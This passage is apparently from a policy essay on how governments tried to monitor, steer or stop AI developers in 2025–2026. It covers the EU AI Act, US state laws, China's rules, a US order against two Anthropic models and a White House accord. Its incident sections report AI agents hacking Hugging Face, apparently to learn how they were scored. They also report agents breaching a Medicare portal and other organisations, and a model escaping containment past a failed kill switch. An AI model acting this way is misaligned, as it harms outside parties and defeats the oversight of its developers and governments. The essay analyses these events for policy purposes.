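| EU AI Act: enforcement against developers of general-purpose models | Monitoring, steering, stopping sales | April 2021 | August 2026 | 64 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Monitoring | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| California's SB 53 | Monitoring | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| China's rules on generative AI | Monitoring, steering | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
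| White House accord: hiring of auditors | Monitoring | September 2026 | Due by 31 December 2026 | 3 months |
| US order against two Anthropic models | Stopping sales | Release in June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Less than a week |

Outside China, a new law took at least a year. The American order was quick because it used a power that officials already had.

### The European Union's AI Act

Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists August 2026 as the start of enforcement, so the Commission could not fine developers for ignoring those duties during the first year.

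The duties are heaviest for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), because the law presumes that these models pose a "systemic risk". A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, this includes the risk of losing control of the model.

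The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules and can demand documents, test models and order a developer to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The EU cannot make a company in California stop training a model, but few companies would want to lose the European market.

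The EU has also postponed part of the law. Its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. The later date is more than seven years after the Commission proposed the law.

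The EU took 40 months to pass the AI Act and eight months to postpone part of it. This suggests that European legislators can move faster when they agree on what they want. But they also postponed it because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. The postponement did not affect the rules on general-purpose models, which matter more for a takeoff.

Enforcing those rules takes experts whom AI companies also want to hire. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030, a target that would be too late if forecasters who expect AGI before 2028 are right.

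### State laws and federal opposition

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and Congress did not replace it. Several states then passed their own laws.

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed a less strict bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws.

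| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governor signed** | September 2025 | December 2025; final version March 2026 | July 2026 |
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| **Time to report a serious incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Yearly outside audit** | No | No | Yes |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

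The California, New York and Illinois laws all put their main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Illinois counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California uses the same measure, and New York has adopted California's definition (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). California and Illinois shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident puts lives in imminent danger.

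These laws are almost entirely about monitoring. Officials can punish a developer for failing to publish its plan or follow it, but they cannot deny it permission to launch. New York comes closest to requiring a licence. A large developer must file a disclosure with a new state office to operate there, but the disclosure mainly covers the developer's owners and contacts.

California's law covers developers' internal use of their own models, which Chan and colleagues found other rules neglected. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, according to a summary of the bill republished by the law firm Sidley. Officials might therefore learn about a dangerous system before the public can buy it. However, they would learn only what the company had found, and the law does not require them to check it.

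The state penalties are tiny compared with what developers stand to earn. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's 3% fine would be $600 million. A developer might still obey the state laws to protect its reputation, or because a violation would help people who later sued it.

Like any fixed limit on computation, the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP will also become less effective as algorithms improve, because models will need less computation to reach the same capabilities. California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but legislators would have to adopt them.

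The Trump administration has put more effort into preventing such laws than into regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but Illinois passed its law anyway.

### China's rules

China regulated chatbots much faster than the EU. Its internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and a milder version took effect four months later. If a generative AI service offered to the public in China could influence public opinion, the company offering it has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the state. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

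The Chinese state can therefore keep a model off its domestic market, and it gained this power without slowing its developers so much that they could no longer compete. But it has used the power mainly to steer what chatbots tell people. The rules require content to respect "core socialist values", and they exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public, so they would do little to restrict a laboratory working towards superintelligence in private. An amendment to the cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026 included a general commitment to better assessment of AI risks.

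### Two models taken offline

The American government changed its approach after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) writes that the government had previously left companies relatively unrestricted because it believed this would help the United States beat China.

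On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. The National Security Agency would decide which models qualified. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages 30 days of early access, down from 90 in earlier drafts. According to a consultant cited by PPC Land, Trump had delayed signing the stricter version after objections from industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser. The signed order stated that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing.

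Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it received the order at 5:21 p.m. and had to switch the models off for every customer to be sure of complying. It did so the same day. The Associated Press (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

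Anthropic and the government disagreed about the reason for the export controls. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, and that recalling models over such flaws would halt new releases across the industry. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been unwilling to address the government's concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The letter gave no details, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

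The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

On 26 June, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. It did so at the government's request, without waiting for an order. Officials approved a general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that together these steps amount to licensing without a law. The think tank opposes Trump on most things, but its description fits what happened to both companies.

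These events count against Kurzweil's claim that regulation has no measurable effect. A democratic government took a product off the market in one evening, even though commercial demand was enormous and, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people could use it. The government also delayed a competitor's product just by asking.

These events do not show that the government could stop a takeoff. The order restricted who could use the models, but Anthropic's American staff could still work with them and train their successors. Cutting off foreign staff probably slowed some research, but an intelligence explosion inside the company could have continued while customers waited for access.

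The government also acted only after the launch, although its officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before. The power to stop a model is of limited use if officials learn too late that they need to use it. Anthropic could withdraw the models because it ran them on computers it controlled. If people had downloaded the model files, Anthropic could not have recalled them.

Unwritten powers are also easy to misuse. Anthropic was already in court with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to keep its AI out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Chan and colleagues had warned that a government could hold back every company except a favoured one. The Center for American Progress fears something similar, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic wrote that the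 government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

### Two break-ins and who learned of them

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a cybersecurity test. METR found in an investigation published in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

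Some people at OpenAI may have seen the danger earlier. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A deadline for reporting incidents would not have brought those warnings to officials, because there was no incident to report yet. California's whistleblower protections might have, if an employee had been willing to use them.

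The European response is the best example so far of a government trying to monitor AI companies against their wishes. It went as follows:

- On 2 August the AI Office gained its powers of enforcement.
- On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports.
- In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office had judged them insufficient.
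- In November the Commission asked the two companies for more, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since.

‘AI must remain under human direction’ (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market. If they are right, the EU's strongest powers begin after the stage when a takeoff would probably start. The Commission can answer that developers must manage a model's risks throughout its life, including during training, and no court has settled the question.

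California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the attack. The state argues that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A lawsuit may take years, but it could achieve more than SB 53, which relies on fines, because a court can order a company to change how it works.

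SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. The law counts loss of control of a model as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, which breaking into a website normally doesn't. It separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside tests meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

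The Australian government had even less warning. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In December 2025 his government had dropped a plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and decided to rely on existing laws, but by November 2026 it was planning tougher rules.

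Davidson and colleagues allow about three months for training a new leading model. In a fast takeoff, a government that took that long to learn of incidents would be reacting to systems the company had already replaced.

A delay like this can arise because a company notices an incident late or because it reports it late, and a legal deadline only prevents late reporting. In Illinois, for example, the 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to believe that an incident occurred. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The number of old cases suggests that the company's monitoring was part of the problem. The American state laws would not have required a report to Canberra in any case.

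Governments could rely less on what companies choose to tell them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that asked EU leaders to check developers' claims, such as those about their use of computing power, because the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The AI Office has at least begun to follow the automation of AI research, and briefed one of its advisory bodies on it in November.

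### The White House accord

Washington's main response to the incidents was a set of pledges. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes AI models as well as rockets. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

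1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. It also makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

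The accord had no deadlines at first. The president's AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, agreed on some with the companies on 3 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

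The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards the auditors are supposed to check. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings, and that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", mentions no consequences for breaking it.

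The accord improves on the state laws by covering training as well as release, and it should produce auditors a year before Illinois requires them. It may also have more force than its text suggests, since the companies had seen what happened to Anthropic in June. But they would have to guess what the government might punish, which a law would specify.

The accord does not limit how capable a model may become or how fast a company may develop it. Companies can still choose to slow down. Shortly before the signing, TechSpot reported that OpenAI had paused training after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed. OpenAI could decide when to end that pause.

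### Voters, lawsuits and a new Congress

Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 Americans voted against data centres in nearly all of the 41 ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Weeks earlier, Trump had told reporters that communities should oppose data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". The voters were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution, whereas Kurzweil had expected opponents of technology to raise ethical objections, which he thought progress would get around.

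A few dozen local restrictions on data centres will not stop AI, because a company that cannot build in one town can usually build in another. If the restrictions spread, they could still raise costs and cause delays, as local opposition did for nuclear power. They are a crude restraint because they affect a data centre that serves hospitals as much as one that trains the most dangerous models. They might also push construction to countries with looser rules.

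State attorneys general have taken OpenAI to court. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI defends its protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. These cases concern harm to individual users, so they will probably influence how companies design chatbots but have little effect on research into more capable systems.

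The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the same November elections and take control in January 2027. People disagree about how much AI contributed. A Financial Times article that Uuk summarises cited voter surveys in which concern about AI and data centres was part of the reason for the result. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

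Trump could veto such a law, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. Committees do not need his signature to hold hearings or issue subpoenas. From January, they will be able to demand internal safety documents from AI companies and ask officials why they acted against Anthropic, so monitoring may improve before Congress passes a law.

### Whether governments lacked the will or the ability

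This record could mean that governments follow events they do not control and leave restraint to the companies, or that they could have restrained AI and chose not to.

The order of events supports the first reading. The United States changed its policy after Anthropic announced Mythos, the accord came after the break-ins, and Australia reconsidered stricter rules after its health system was a target. Each time, a company had already built the system that worried officials.

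*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, August 2025) explains that officials in Washington often assumed the companies had their AI under control, while people in the industry expected regulation to solve the problem. Many members of Congress did not seem to believe that companies were trying to build superintelligence, so they had no reason to use their powers to restrain it.

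Disbelief explains less of what happened in the second half of 2026. On 30 June CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked another company. In September the government's response was still an agreement without penalties.

American leaders' statements fit the second reading better, since none of the three cited here claimed that binding rules were impossible. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. At the signing of the accord, Trump said AI companies should police themselves, and the same day he promised not to "stifle" the technology. Sacks, who had opposed the longer review in May, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

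Vance came closer to that in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it had to, the vice president replied that he did not know, because China might not pause as well. This answer falls between the two readings and matches Vinge's argument. The government might be able to stop American companies but still not get the worldwide pause it would want.

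Lobbying and a general dislike of regulation seem more likely than fear of China to explain why the administration made audits voluntary. Fear of China could explain why it would not limit how capable American models become, but a law requiring developers to hire an auditor and publish the results need not delay a model by more than a few weeks, and the administration itself held up GPT-5.6 for twelve days. It also allowed sales of advanced chips to China despite that fear.

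The industry was divided over binding rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Basu calls the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, described the accord as only "a start". His position makes sense if he fears that a company slowing down alone would lose to its rivals, since a law would slow them too. It may also be self-serving, since Anthropic is in a legal fight with the administration and has reason to want clear rules. The company has kept releasing new models, and it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus.

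The evidence suggests that governments can stop the sale of an AI model but do not always choose to. The United States did it in an evening, China has required approval for public chatbots since 2023, and the EU has the legal power but has not used it. Inability explains more of their failures in monitoring. The EU's AI Office wanted information and was legally entitled to it, but in November it was still asking about attacks that took place in the summer. Better funding would help, but officials would also need ways to check what companies tell them.

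No government has tried to slow or stop AI development itself, so there is almost no evidence about whether one could. Better evidence may come in 2027. If Congress passes a law with mandatory audits and Trump vetoes it, the obstacle will clearly have been a lack of will. If he signs it and the auditors cannot tell what the companies' systems are doing, that will be evidence that governments' ability is limited too.
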